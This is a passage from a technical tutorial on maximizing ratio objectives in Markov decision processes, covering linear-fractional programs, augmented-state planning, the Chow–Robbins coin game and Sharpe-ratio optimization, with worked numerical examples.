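A test can also apply the penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.8, to evaluate systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The systems receive only the questions, so the score measures how cautious they are by default. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues for stating the threshold instead. One model can then be the best at every threshold, by answering more questions when t is low and fewer when it is high. If the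 threshold is hidden, a model has to use the same level of caution whatever the penalty, so which model scores best depends on the penalty the evaluator chose.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also tests a rule of the kind described earlier, giving t points for declining a question. The total is C − tA plus t points for every question, so the incentives are the same as under C − tA as long as the number of questions is fixed.

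## Solving the same problem as a linear-fractional program

Dinkelbach's method solves one planning problem for each trial value of the ratio. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can instead find the best ratio of expectations by solving a single linear-fractional program. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies x(s, a), each the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s.

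### Visit frequencies as unknowns

In a unichain process, a set of numbers x(s, a) gives the visit frequencies of some stationary policy if it meets three conditions:

- No x(s, a) is negative.
- The numbers add up to 1, because the agent is always in some state and taking some action.
- For every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = Σ x(s′, a) P(s | s′, a), where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a.

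The last condition is the balance constraint. In the long run, the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. In terms of these frequencies, the ratio is again

Σ x(s, a)n(s, a) / Σ x(s, a)d(s, a).

The numerator, the denominator and the conditions are all linear in x, so maximizing the quotient under these conditions is a linear-fractional program.

von Essen, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Semi-Symbolic Computation of Efficient Controllers in Probabilistic Environments*, give a small example with a production line, where the goal is the lowest cost per item. In its slow, medium and fast modes, the line makes 1, 2 or 3 items per step, costs 2, 4 or 7, and breaks down with probability 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. Each attempt at repair takes a step, costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.99. In medium mode, the balance constraint requires 0.15/0.99 ≈ 0.152 repair steps for every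 working step. The cost per item is therefore (4 + 0.152 · 5)/2 = 2.38, compared with 2.51 in slow mode and 2.67 in fast mode.

Derman formulated the problem this way in 1962 for denominators that are always positive. According to Kordonis and colleagues, he first wrote a fractional program and then turned it into a linear one. Ren and Krogh found the same kind of ratio in embedded processes, which record a larger process only at selected moments. They gave a linear-programming algorithm for it and several iterative ones.

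Derman's objective was a ratio of expectations, whereas von Essen and Jobstmann compute the ratio for each infinite run and then average over runs. In a unichain process, the two objectives have the same value for every stationary policy, so they lead to the same program.

### The Charnes–Cooper transformation

Most software solves linear programs, not fractional ones. Charnes and Cooper's change of variables, also from 1962, turns one into the other. Let

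t = 1 / Σ x(s, a)d(s, a) and y(s, a) = t · x(s, a).

The objective becomes Σ y(s, a)n(s, a), with no denominator. The balance constraint keeps its form because both sides are multiplied by t. The numbers y now add up to t instead of 1, and the definition of t becomes the condition

Σ y(s, a)d(s, a) = 1.

If d measures hours, y(s, a) is the number of times per hour that the agent takes action a in state s, and t is the number of steps per hour. The objective is then pay per hour.

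To read the policy back, divide each y(s, a) by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σ_b y(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

This gives 0/0 for a state that the agent never visits in the long run. In a unichain process, the agent can take any action there, because it eventually leaves that state and never returns.

Suttle, Koppel and Liu note in *Policy Gradient for Ratio Optimization* that the transformation also works if the numerator is a concave function f of the frequencies, such as one with diminishing returns. The new objective, t · f(y/t), is also concave, so standard methods can still find the optimum.

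### The job example as a linear program

In the job example, let S be the number of searches per hour. Let A₁ and A₂ be the numbers of type 1 and type 2 jobs the agent accepts per hour, and R₁ and R₂ the numbers it declines. The program is to maximize 10A₁ + 3A₂ subject to

- A₁ + R₁ = S/2,
- A₂ + R₂ = S/2,
- S + 4A₁ + 3A₂ = 1,

with no variable negative. The first two lines are balance constraints, since half of all searches lead to each type of job. The third divides each hour between searching and working.

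The problem is small enough to solve by hand. Using the third line to replace S, and requiring R₁ and R₂ not to be negative, leaves two inequalities:

6A₁ + 3A₂ ≤ 1 and 4A₁ + 5A₂ ≤ 1.

Together with A₁ ≥ 0 and A₂ ≥ 0, these describe a region with four corners, one for each deterministic policy.

| A₁ | A₂ | Jobs accepted | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| 0 | 1/5 | Type 2 only | 0.60 |
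| 1/9 | 1/9 | Both types | 1.44 |
| 1/6 | 0 | Type 1 only | 1.67 |

The best corner is A₁ = 1/6, A₂ = 0. To confirm that no other point is better, we can multiply the first inequality by 5/3, which gives 10A₁ + 5A₂ ≤ 5/3. Pay per hour is 10A₁ + 3A₂, so it can't exceed 5/3 either.

At this corner, S = 1/3, R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1/6. The agent searches once every three hours, accepts every type 1 job and declines every type 2 job.

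Linear-programming software usually also reports a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes with the constraint's right-hand side. The multiplier on S + 4A₁ + 3A₂ = 1 is 5/3, the same λ* that Dinkelbach's method finds. The multipliers on the balance constraints are the biases of the states, so solving the program once gives everything in the optimality equation from the previous section.

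### Why a constraint can make randomizing optimal

A linear function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. In the program for y, a corner has at most as many positive variables as the process has states. Each state that the agent keeps visiting needs at least one of these variables, which leaves none for a second action, so the policy is deterministic.

Kordonis and colleagues show the same thing by plotting each policy's two long-run averages as a point. The attainable points fill a polygon, and each corner belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. Their proof requires only that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, excluding states that every stationary policy eventually leaves for good. It does not need the unichain condition.

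A side constraint can cut through the region and create corners that do not correspond to any deterministic policy. Suppose the agent must complete at least 0.2 jobs per hour, so A₁ + A₂ ≥ 0.2. Accepting only type 1 jobs completes 0.167 per hour, which is too few. Accepting both types completes 0.222 per hour and earns 1.44 per hour. Accepting only type 2 jobs just meets the minimum but earns 0.60 per hour.

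The best point is now where A₁ + A₂ = 0.2 crosses 6A₁ + 3A₂ = 1, at A₁ = 0.133 and A₂ = 0.067. The agent searches 0.267 times per hour and so finds 0.133 type 2 jobs per hour, of which it accepts half. It earns 1.53 an hour, more than either deterministic policy that meets the minimum. (An agent with a little memory could accept every other type 2 job instead of tossing a coin.)

One extra constraint allows one more positive variable at a corner, so the agent can mix two actions in one state. Zadorojniy and colleagues use the corresponding result for maximizing reward at a fixed level of risk, which is that some optimal policy is deterministic except perhaps in one state, where it randomizes between two actions.

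The multipliers alone cannot produce this mixture. The multiplier on the throughput constraint is 4, which corresponds to a bonus of 4 per completed job. With that bonus, accepting only type 1 jobs brings in 7 per 3-hour cycle, and accepting both types brings in 10.5 per 4.5-hour cycle. Both policies earn 2.33 an hour, so maximizing the hourly reward does not determine that exactly half of the type 2 jobs should be accepted, while the linear program gives that proportion directly.

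### Local maxima

A function is quasiconcave if its value anywhere between two points is at least the lower of its values at those points. The ratio is quasiconcave in the visit frequencies. In fact, along a straight line between two sets of frequencies, it rises all the way, falls all the way or stays constant. If one set of frequencies x has a lower ratio than another set x′, any small move from x toward x′ raises the ratio, so a search over frequencies can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

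A search over the policy's own parameters can. Suppose an agent chooses in each cycle between a familiar job, which pays 2 and takes 1 hour, and a trip to a new site. At the site, it can do a job that pays 6 or waste its time, and either way the trip takes 2 hours. If it goes to the site with probability p and does the job there with probability u, its pay per hour is

(2(1 − p) + 6pu) / (1 + p).

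The best policy is p = u = 1, which earns 3. But an agent that starts at p = 0 and u = 0.1 earns 2 and cannot improve with small changes to p and u. Raising p to 0.1 lowers its rate to 1.69, and changing u has no effect because the agent never visits the site. In terms of frequencies, a small move toward the best policy means making a few trips and always doing the job on them. With p = 0.1 and u = 1, the agent earns 2.18. This barely changes the frequencies, but it requires u to jump from 0.1 to 1.

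Suttle and colleagues prove that every point with a zero gradient is a global optimum if the parameters and the visit frequencies correspond one to one, the correspondence is sufficiently smooth, and the attainable frequencies form a convex set. The new-site example violates the first condition because every value of u gives the same frequencies when p = 0. Neural networks generally violate it too, because many different sets of weights produce the same policy. So the theorem explains why gradient methods sometimes find the best ratio, but gives little assurance that they will do so for large learned policies.

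### Processes that are not unichain

Without the unichain condition, the program can return frequencies that the agent cannot reach. An earlier section described an agent that either gets lucky once and earns 4 an hour forever, or must choose between a quick job and a slow job in every cycle. Frequencies that keep the agent in the lucky branch forever satisfy every balance constraint, so the program gives a best ratio of 4, even though half of all runs never enter that branch.

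If the objective is the average across runs of the long-run ratio, the designer can solve the problem one region at a time. The regions are end components, sets of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Chen and colleagues solve the fractional program in each region that meets their requirements. They then use each region's best ratio as its reward per step in an ordinary long-run average problem, which determines where the agent should settle. In the example, the best ratio is 4 in the lucky region and 1.5, achieved with the slow job, in the unlucky one, so the average is 2.75.

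The designer cannot solve the regions separately for the ratio of expectations, because the best choice after an unlucky start depends on the pay after a lucky one. The designer has to add variables that track how probability flows from the starting state into each region. These variables enter the problem linearly, so the Charnes–Cooper transformation still applies. The resulting solution uses the quick job and has a ratio of 2.50.

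Recovering the policy from the frequencies also takes more care, because an arbitrary action in a state with zero frequency might now trap the agent in a worse region. In those states, the designer must choose actions that lead toward the states with positive frequency.

### Zero and negative denominators

The transformation divides by the average denominator, so von Essen and Jobstmann require that average to be positive under every policy before they set up the program. If some policy keeps adding to N but never to D, the ratio has no upper limit. The linear program is then unbounded, which the solver will report.

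A policy that adds to neither total is harder to notice. Suppose a question-answering system receives one question per step. Answering all the questions it is surest of gives the same precision as answering a millionth of them, so both policies are optimal and a solver may return either. Here t is the number of questions received per answer given, so requiring t ≤ 100 prevents this by guaranteeing at least one answer per 100 questions.

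Kordonis and colleagues allow denominators to be negative, as when a system partly recovers from wear, but consider only policies with positive average wear. The condition Σ y(s, a)d(s, a) = 1 imposes the same restriction, because a nonnegative y can satisfy it only if the policy's average wear is positive. When some policy makes a profit, they also assume that every policy without positive average wear loses money. Otherwise, a battery could earn money forever without wearing out.

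### Places the agent must visit or avoid

Chen and colleagues require their robot to keep returning to certain target states forever, but they set no minimum frequency, so there may be no best stationary policy. For example, suppose the job-seeking agent must keep reporting to an office, and each report takes an unpaid hour. If it reports after each cycle with probability δ, it earns 5/(3 + δ) an hour. Any positive δ satisfies the requirement, and a smaller one always earns more, but δ = 0 is not allowed.

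Chen and colleagues therefore look for a policy within a chosen margin ε of the best possible ratio. They solve the fractional program without the requirement, then mix the resulting policy with a small amount of another that visits every state. They derive how small that amount must be. For the job-seeking agent, a margin of 0.01 allows δ to be about 0.018, or one report every 55 cycles.

An agent with unlimited memory could reach the full 1.67 by reporting after 10 cycles, then 100, then 1,000 and so on, but designers seldom want visits to become ever rarer. If the visits matter, it is better to set a minimum frequency for them, which adds one more linear constraint. No adjustment is needed when the most efficient route already passes through a target, as in Chen and colleagues' test on a 9 × 9 grid, where a robot collected items and earned its reward by delivering them to the target states.

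Von Essen and Jobstmann handle things the agent must never do by adding to the state a small automaton that detects violations. In their example, a server must never acknowledge two clients at once and should minimize requests per useful acknowledgment. The combined process had 24 states and took less than 100 milliseconds to build and solve. The best server received about 1.2 requests per useful acknowledgment, so it served about 83 percent of requests.

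### When to prefer this route to iterating on λ

The linear program is the better choice when the designer has a complete model of moderate size and wants to impose constraints. It finds a randomized policy when one is needed, and its multipliers show how much tightening each constraint would worsen the objective. In the throughput example, raising the minimum by 0.01 jobs per hour would lower pay by about 0.04 an hour.

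Zadorojniy and colleagues point out that the ratio problem can be solved in polynomial time because linear programs can. As of their 2023 paper, it was an open question whether the number of arithmetic operations can be bounded by the number of states and actions alone, however large the numbers in the problem. They give such a bound for cases where the actions have a fixed order of risk, as when an investor chooses how much to invest.

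Iterating on λ is usually better for very large models without side constraints. The linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair, while each round of the iteration is an ordinary planning problem, for which many specialized methods exist. Von Essen and colleagues combined the iteration with a method that groups equivalent states. They solved a model of computers competing for a shared resource, with 668,836 states, in 105 seconds.

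How well this works depends more on the number of groups than on the number of states. The largest model had 8.7 billion states but at most 389 groups, and solving it took 4.3 seconds. Its denominator just counted steps. A network model with only 89,586 states had up to 29,427 groups and took 49 minutes.

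## Optimizing an expected ratio by keeping the counts in the state

The λ method and the linear program both maximize the ratio of expectations, E[N]/E[D]. For the expected ratio, E[N/D], the best action depends on the totals of N and D so far. If the designer adds those totals to the state, the expected ratio becomes an ordinary expected sum, and standard planning methods can maximize it.

### The construction

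An augmented state is a triple (s, N, D), where s is the original state and N and D are the numerator and denominator totals so far. After each action, s changes with its usual probabilities, and the amounts from that step are added to N and D. If runs have a time limit, the state also needs the number of steps left, unless it can be computed from D. The agent receives a reward of N/D when the run ends and no reward before that.

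Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive the Bellman equation for this kind of state. Without discounting, let Vₖ(s, N, D) be the largest expected final ratio with k steps left. Then V₀(s, N, D) = N/D, and

Vₖ(s, N, D) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′, N + n(s, a), D + d(s, a)).

The planner starts with k = 0 and works backward. In the job example with two cycles per run, suppose the agent finds a type 2 job in the second cycle. The table gives the final ratio for each choice.

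| First cycle | Totals after it | Accept the type 2 job | Decline it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a type 1 job | 10 in 5 hours | 13/9 = 1.44 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Accepted a type 2 job | 3 in 4 hours | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Declined a job | 0 in 1 hour | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/2 = 0 |

The agent should decline only if it has already done a type 1 job. In the first cycle, accepting a type 2 job gives an expected final ratio of ½ · 13/9 + ½ · 0.75 = 1.10, and declining it gives ½ · 10/6 + ½ · 0.60 = 1.13, so the agent should decline. This is the policy with an expected ratio of 1.483 in the earlier comparison of the two averages.

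The totals have to record what happened in each step. In an ordinary sum, the designer can replace a random reward of 0 or 1 with its average of ½. If a planner did the same with the coin flips here, N/D would always be ½, and it would miss the benefit of stopping after a head. The equation above assumes, as Peng and colleagues do, that the state and action determine the amounts added. If an attempt can succeed or fail at random, the amount added to N has to depend on the outcome.

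### Paying the change in the ratio

The agent can also receive its reward along the way. Let qₜ be the running ratio after t steps, with q₀ = 0, and pay qₜ₊₁ − qₜ for the step from t to t + 1. Over T steps, the payments add up to

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (q_T − q_{T−1}) = q_T − q₀ = N/D.

Every intermediate ratio is added once and subtracted once, so only the final ratio remains (a telescoping sum). While D is zero, q keeps the value the designer assigned to an empty run. If that value is 1 instead of 0, the rewards add up to N/D − 1, which ranks policies in the same order.

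The telescoping rewards sum to the final ratio on every run, so their expected sum is E[N/D] under every policy. If the expected ratio is the right goal, they therefore rank all policies correctly, whereas the reward n − λ*d can misrank suboptimal ones.

A discount factor below 1 breaks the cancellation. If γᵗ multiplies the payment for the step from t to t + 1, the total is

γ^{T−1} q_T + (1 − γ)(q₁ + γq₂ + … + γ^{T−2} q_{T−1}).

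This is a weighted average of all the running ratios, so the agent gains from having a high ratio early. In the first of the two ten-step runs from the second section, the ratio is 1.0 until a failure on the last step cuts it to 0.5. In the second, it climbs from 0 to 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the first run earns 1 − 0.5 · 0.9⁹ = 0.81 and the second earns 0.73. With γ = 0.99, the second run correctly earns more, but the amounts are 0.54 and 0.88 instead of the final ratios, 0.5 and 0.9.

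The simplest solution is to set γ to 1, which is safe because the runs are finite. If the software requires a smaller value, the designer can divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, but over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 this multiplies the last rewards by more than 20,000. Giving N/D as a single reward at the end also works if all runs are equally long, since discounting then multiplies every score by the same number. If run lengths vary, discounting favors short runs.

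Whether the reward comes at the end or along the way makes no difference to a planner with a complete model. When an agent learns from recorded runs, however, Kim and colleagues prefer to give rewards along the way, because each action then gets its own share of the credit.

### The same mapping for other objectives

Nägele and colleagues apply the same construction to any function of a run's rewards, such as the largest or smallest reward. The designer needs a summary h of the past, a rule for updating h after each reward, and a rule for calculating a substitute reward from h and the latest original reward. They prove that the expected sum of the substitute rewards equals the expected value of the original objective under every policy, even if the rewards and transitions are random.

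A suitable summary always exists, because h can be the list of all past rewards. That list grows with every step, so a summary of fixed size is much more practical. Nägele and colleagues show that one exists if the objective depends only on the number of steps and a fixed number of running quantities, each of which the agent can update by an operation such as adding, multiplying or taking a maximum. A ratio needs two running sums. An ordinary mean is also a ratio, but their formula for its new rewards has an extra 1 in each denominator. The new rewards therefore add up to the original total divided by T + 1 rather than T, which can favor longer runs.

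Their smallest test case shows why the agent needs the summary. The objective is the smaller of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent should gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1, which gives an average of −0.15. An earlier method that did not store the first reward always took the 0 and averaged −0.5.

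Nägele and colleagues also tested the mapping on larger problems with reinforcement learning. In a simulated moon landing, penalizing a spacecraft for its highest speed consistently gave a better balance between speed and landing performance than penalizing its squared speed at every step. In a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, rewarding the best diagram found during a run took about half as much training as rewarding the sum of the improvements. With runs of many hundreds of steps, however, this kind of reward made learning slow at first.

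Nägele and colleagues tested only the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean of an investment's returns by their standard deviation. In the years used for training, agents that used the mapping to maximize the exact ratio averaged 13.33, compared with 10.51 for agents trained on an older approximation. In later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, which is not a significant difference. They attribute this to overfitting.

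### A coin game with free stopping

In the Chow–Robbins game, a player flips a fair coin, may stop after any flip, and receives a payoff equal to the fraction of heads so far. Elton (2023), in *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for Almost All n*, traces the problem to Breiman, who posed it in 1964 in connection with tests of extrasensory perception. Chow and Robbins published the first analysis a year later. The flips are independent, so the augmented state consists only of the counts of heads and tails.

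With at most two flips, the player should stop after a head, because stopping gives 1 and flipping again gives 0.75 on average. After a tail, the player should flip again, which gives 0.25 on average instead of 0. The expected value of the game is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.625.

If at most three flips are allowed, the planner starts with the positions after two flips and works back. The position 1–0 means 1 head and no tails.

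| Position | Stop | Flip again |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0.500 | ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1/3 = 0.500 |
| 0–2 | 0 | ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 0 = 0.167 |
| 1–0 | 1.000 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.500 = 0.750 |
| 0–1 | 0 | ½ · 0.500 + ½ · 0.167 = 0.333 |

The player again stops after a first head and continues after a first tail, so the game is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.333 = 0.667. With four flips it is worth 0.693, and with five flips 0.708.

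Without a limit, the player can always get at least ½ by waiting, because the numbers of heads and tails eventually become equal with probability 1. Stopping as soon as heads are ahead has an expected payoff of π/4, or about 0.785. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) proves that the best rule does only slightly better, with an expected payoff between 0.79295301 and 0.79295560.

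The best rule needs both counts, not just their ratio. The share of heads is 2/3 at both 2–1 and 4–2, but the player should continue at 2–1 and stop at 4–2. Another head would raise the payoff to 0.75 at 2–1, but only to 0.714 at 4–2. A tail lowers the expected payoff by roughly 0.08 in either case, so the gamble is worthwhile only at 2–1. Because a head leads to a different ratio from each position, the ratio alone is also not enough to keep track of the game.

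The table shows part of the optimal rule from Häggström and Wästlund. For each lead of heads over tails, the player should stop if there have been few flips and continue if there have been many.

| Lead | Last position to stop at | Share of heads there | First position to continue from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 1.000 | 2–1 |
| 2 | 5–3 | 0.625 | 6–4 |
| 3 | 9–6 | 0.600 | 10–7 |
| 4 | 16–12 | 0.571 | 17–13 |
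| 10 | 82–72 | 0.532 | 83–73 |

The share of heads at which the player should stop falls toward ½ as the game goes on, because later flips change the ratio less. For large n, the threshold after n flips is about ½ + 0.42/√n.

### The ratio of expectations in the coin game

The player's stopping rule cannot affect the ratio of expectations as long as the number of flips is limited. Each flip adds half a head on average, whatever has happened before, so the average of N − D/2 is zero under every rule, and E[N]/E[D] is exactly ½. This is a case of Wald's identity, by which the expected sum of a random number of identically distributed terms is the expected number of terms times the mean of each term. The identity holds when the expected number of terms is finite and the decision to stop does not depend on future terms.

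With at most two flips, the best rule for the expected ratio averages 0.75 heads and 1.5 flips. The ratio of these averages is ½, but the expected ratio is 0.625. The difference of 0.125 is the covariance correction from the earlier section. Games that end after one flip always have a ratio of 1, while games with two flips have a ratio of ½ or 0.

This matters when evaluating an agent that can end its own runs. An agent that only guesses coin flips can score close to 0.79 if the evaluator averages the success rates of the runs and sets a generous limit on their length, but it scores about 0.5 if the evaluator divides all successes by all attempts.

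Without a limit, the expected number of flips under the best rule is infinite, even though half of all games end after the first flip. If it were finite, the average final lead of heads over tails would be zero by Wald's identity. But Elton reports that Chow and Robbins proved that an optimal player stops only when heads are ahead, so the final lead is always at least 1. The expected number of heads is also infinite, because heads make up more than half of the flips, so E[N]/E[D] is undefined.

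### Planning without a last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, and the unlimited coin game has none. The Bellman equation alone does not determine the answer either. If V(a, n) is the value of a position with a heads in n flips, the equation is

V(a, n) = max(a/n, ½V(a + 1, n + 1) + ½V(a, n + 1)).

A value of 1 in every position satisfies it, although nobody can earn that much on average.

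Häggström and Wästlund solve this problem by working backward from a distant flip with two sets of values, one too low and one too high. For the low values, they use the larger of a/n and ½, which the player can always get. For the high values, they imagine a player who knows all future flips and stops at the best moment. They prove that this player gets at most

min(¼√(π/n), 1/(2|2a − n|))

more than the low value. After 10 million flips, the two sets differ by at most 0.00014. Working backward never increases the largest difference, and at the start of the game the two values are less than 0.000003 apart.

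If the low value of a position is greater than a/n, the player should continue. If the high value of continuing is less than a/n, the player should stop. In a few positions, neither condition holds. At 16–12, stopping gives 0.5714286. When the calculation started from flip 1,000,000, the high value of continuing was 0.5714326, which was too high to show that stopping is better. When it started from flip 10 million, the high value was 0.5714278, which proved that stopping is better.

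Häggström and Wästlund could not decide seven positions within the first 1,000 flips, the earliest of which was 116–104. They did correct other researchers' suggestion to stop at 68–59, which came from a calculation with a horizon of 50,000 flips. Continuing is slightly better. A planner that cuts off a long problem can make the same kind of mistake, although the loss is small when the two choices are nearly equal.

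*On the S_n/n-Problem* (Christensen and Fischer, 2019) uses tighter bounds to show that the player should stop in all seven positions. For the upper bound, it replaces the coin flips with Brownian motion, a continuous random path. The resulting stopping problem has an exact solution, and its value is never lower than that of the coin game. This bound is enough to decide 5–3. A head leads to 6–3, where the player should stop and receive 0.667. A tail leads to 5–4, which is worth at most 0.582. Continuing is therefore worth at most 0.6244, while stopping gives 0.625.

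Christensen and Fischer calculated the full rule for the first 100,000 flips, and Elton extended it to about 90 million. Elton also proved a formula for the smallest lead at which to stop after n flips. It is approximately

0.840√n − ½ + 0.215/n^¼, rounded up to a whole number.

The formula is correct for all n except a fraction that shrinks to zero as n grows. The exceptions include 8 flips, where it gives a lead of 3 but 2 is enough, and 28 flips, where it gives a lead of 5 but 4 is enough.

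These difficulties arise because the player decides when the game ends. In a unichain process that never ends, early counts stop mattering, so the designer can leave the counts out of the state and use either a penalty on each unit of the denominator or a linear program.

### The size of the augmented problem

Keeping the counts makes the state space much larger. Suppose each step adds 0 or 1 to each total, and N never exceeds D. After up to 100 steps, there are 1 + 2 + … + 101 = 5,151 possible pairs (N, D) for each original state, so a model with 1,000 states grows to about 5 million. With 1,000 steps, there are 501,501 pairs. If the agent can skip attempts, the number of steps left cannot be worked out from D, so the planner also needs a separate set of values for each number of steps remaining.

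Totals in dollars or minutes can require far more states than counts do, because almost every history may have its own pair of totals. After 100 steps with two possible outcomes each, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ pairs.

Sometimes the designer can avoid storing most of the table without losing accuracy. In the coin game, the best decision for each lead changes from stopping to continuing at a single point. Elton could therefore work backward from a billion flips and record the rule in a table with only 20,000 rows. To do this for another problem, a designer first has to prove that its best policy has a similar threshold.

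Rounding the totals is a more general way to shrink the problem. Peng and colleagues round each total down to a multiple of a chosen spacing α after every step, which leaves about (T/α)² pairs for two totals over T steps. The planner can process pairs in parallel if they have the same number of steps left. In their tests, a graphics processor did this about 560 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

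They prove that the resulting policy comes within any chosen error of the best one if α is small enough. The guarantee requires that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in the objective. The ratio N/D violates this near D = 0, where one success can move it from 0 to 1. It meets the condition if N never exceeds D and D is at least some fixed positive number at the end of every run. If that minimum is 10, changing either total changes the ratio by at most a tenth as much.

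Even then, the guarantee can require a very large number of pairs. For an error of at most 0.01 over 100 steps, their formula requires a spacing of 0.0005, which gives about 40 billion pairs. For 0–1 counts, the exact method needs only 5,151, so the designer should not use rounding there.

Peng and colleagues used much coarser spacing in their experiments. In one experiment with an objective close to a ratio, an agent on a 15 × 15 grid collected resources and tried to avoid damage from enemies. Its score was resources^0.4/(damage + 1)^0.6. Their planner averaged 1.34, compared with 0.87 for the best of four simpler methods. But when a taxi had to maximize the smaller of its totals for two groups of passengers, their planner scored 3.00, compared with 4.07 for a method that planned for one group at a time.

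Coarse spacing can also stop a total from growing at all. If every step adds 0.6 and the spacing is 1, the planner rounds the total back down to 0 each time. The spacing should therefore be well below the typical amount added per step. Peng and colleagues found that results generally got worse as they increased the spacing.

For very large problems, a neural network can take the totals as inputs along with the state, so the designer does not need a table or a grid. Nägele and colleagues train their agents this way. Kim and colleagues add the totals so far to each step of a fixed set of recorded runs, then train on those. Using a network loses the guarantee of a near-optimal policy, and the network may select poor actions for totals that were rare in its training data.

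Kim and colleagues also found that a policy can score well on an efficiency objective and still be useless. They trained a simulated walker to maximize its movement raised to the power ρ, divided by its energy use raised to the power 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the objective weighted energy savings so heavily that the walker often collapsed. They prevented this by adding a separate term that heavily penalized the policy as its average safety score approached 80 percent of the maximum.

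## Ratios of reward to variability

In the ratios so far, the numerator and denominator have both been sums of per-step amounts. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare strategies, divides the mean reward by its standard deviation, which is not such a sum. For an investor, the reward is the return in excess of the best riskless alternative.

Ma and colleagues give a small example with three states and three actions in each. The policy with the highest mean reward earns 9, 5 and 4 in the three states. Its mean is 6.17 and its standard deviation is 2.19, so its Sharpe ratio is 2.81. The policy with the highest Sharpe ratio earns 5, 5 and 4. Its mean is lower (4.67), but its standard deviation is only 0.47, so its ratio is 9.90.

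Ordinary planning cannot find this policy for two reasons. The first is that the objective is a quotient, but this can be avoided by subtracting a multiple of the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing. The second is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. It is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, and the mean depends on the whole policy. Both policies above earn 5 in state 2, but this adds a squared distance of 1.36 under the first policy and 0.11 under the second, so no fixed penalty for earning 5 is right for both.

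### Variance per step and variance of the total

The variance can measure how much rewards differ from step to step or how much totals differ from run to run, and these two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose runs last 101 steps and two policies both earn 1 per step on average. The alternating policy earns 0 and 2 in turn, and a coin toss decides which comes first. The independent policy earns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability at every step.

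| Policy | Variance per step | Sharpe ratio per step | Variance of the total | Sharpe ratio of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 2 | 25.25 | 20.1 |

The independent policy has the better ratio per step, but the alternating policy has the better ratio over the whole run. Its rewards alternate between 0 and 2, so its total is always 100 or 102. The variance per step doesn't reflect this consistency because it doesn't depend on the order of the rewards.

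Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, argue that the choice between the variance of the total and the variance per step depends on how often someone checks the results. The variance of the total may suit a long-term investor who looks only at the year's profit, while a bank that monitors its positions every day needs steady daily results. They also prove that the variance of a discounted total is at most the (discounted) variance per step divided by (1 − γ)². A low variance per step therefore limits the variance of the total, but only loosely. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 10,000 times the variance per step, and the variance of the total reaches it only if the reward stays constant within each run.

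The variance of the total is also harder to optimize. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximizing the mean total under a limit on its variance is NP-hard, and that a policy can do better by using past events or randomizing. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, maximize the mean total minus a multiple of its variance. They add the accumulated reward to the state, much as the previous section added the counts. Their algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum in general, but they prove that it finds the global optimum for a standard portfolio problem.

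A third version calculates the mean and standard deviation within each run, then averages the runs' Sharpe ratios. This is an expected ratio, so the method from the previous section applies. In their portfolio test, Nägele and colleagues kept the number of steps so far and the running averages of the return and squared return in the state.

The Sharpe ratio also penalizes good luck. Suppose each step pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so the ratio is 0.67. If the agent throws away 9 from every payment of 11, the mean falls to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 0.3, which raises the ratio to 3.67. When variability is measured by the variance of the total reward, an agent that has been lucky early in a run can have a similar reason to seek losses later, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out.

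### Turning the Sharpe ratio into a sum

Ma and colleagues use the per-step variance of the reward, either long-run or discounted. Let μ be the mean reward, σ² the variance of the reward, and E[r²] the average squared reward. Their method removes the two obstacles in four steps.

1. Square the ratio. The objective becomes μ²/σ², which has the variance in the denominator instead of its square root.
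2. Put a price β on the variance, as in Dinkelbach's method. The best policy maximizes μ² − βσ² when β equals the best achievable value of μ²/σ².
3. Replace μ², which is not a sum of rewards either. Since μ² = E[r²] − σ², the objective is the same as E[r²] − (1 + β)σ². The first term is now the average of an ordinary reward, r², and only the variance remains.
4. Replace the unknown mean inside the variance with a guess y. The agent then receives a reward of r² − (1 + β)(r − y)² at each step, and ordinary planning can maximize its average.

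(The paper's introduction says that β should equal the best Sharpe ratio, but its theorem correctly uses the square.)

The fourth step works because

E[(r − y)²] = σ² + (μ − y)².

A wrong guess always makes the variance look larger, so a policy's average reward in step 4 is its true score from step 3 minus a penalty of (1 + β)(μ − y)². The penalty is zero when the guess y equals the policy's mean μ. Choosing the policy and the guess together to maximize the average reward therefore gives the policy with the best true score.

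### Searching for the right guess

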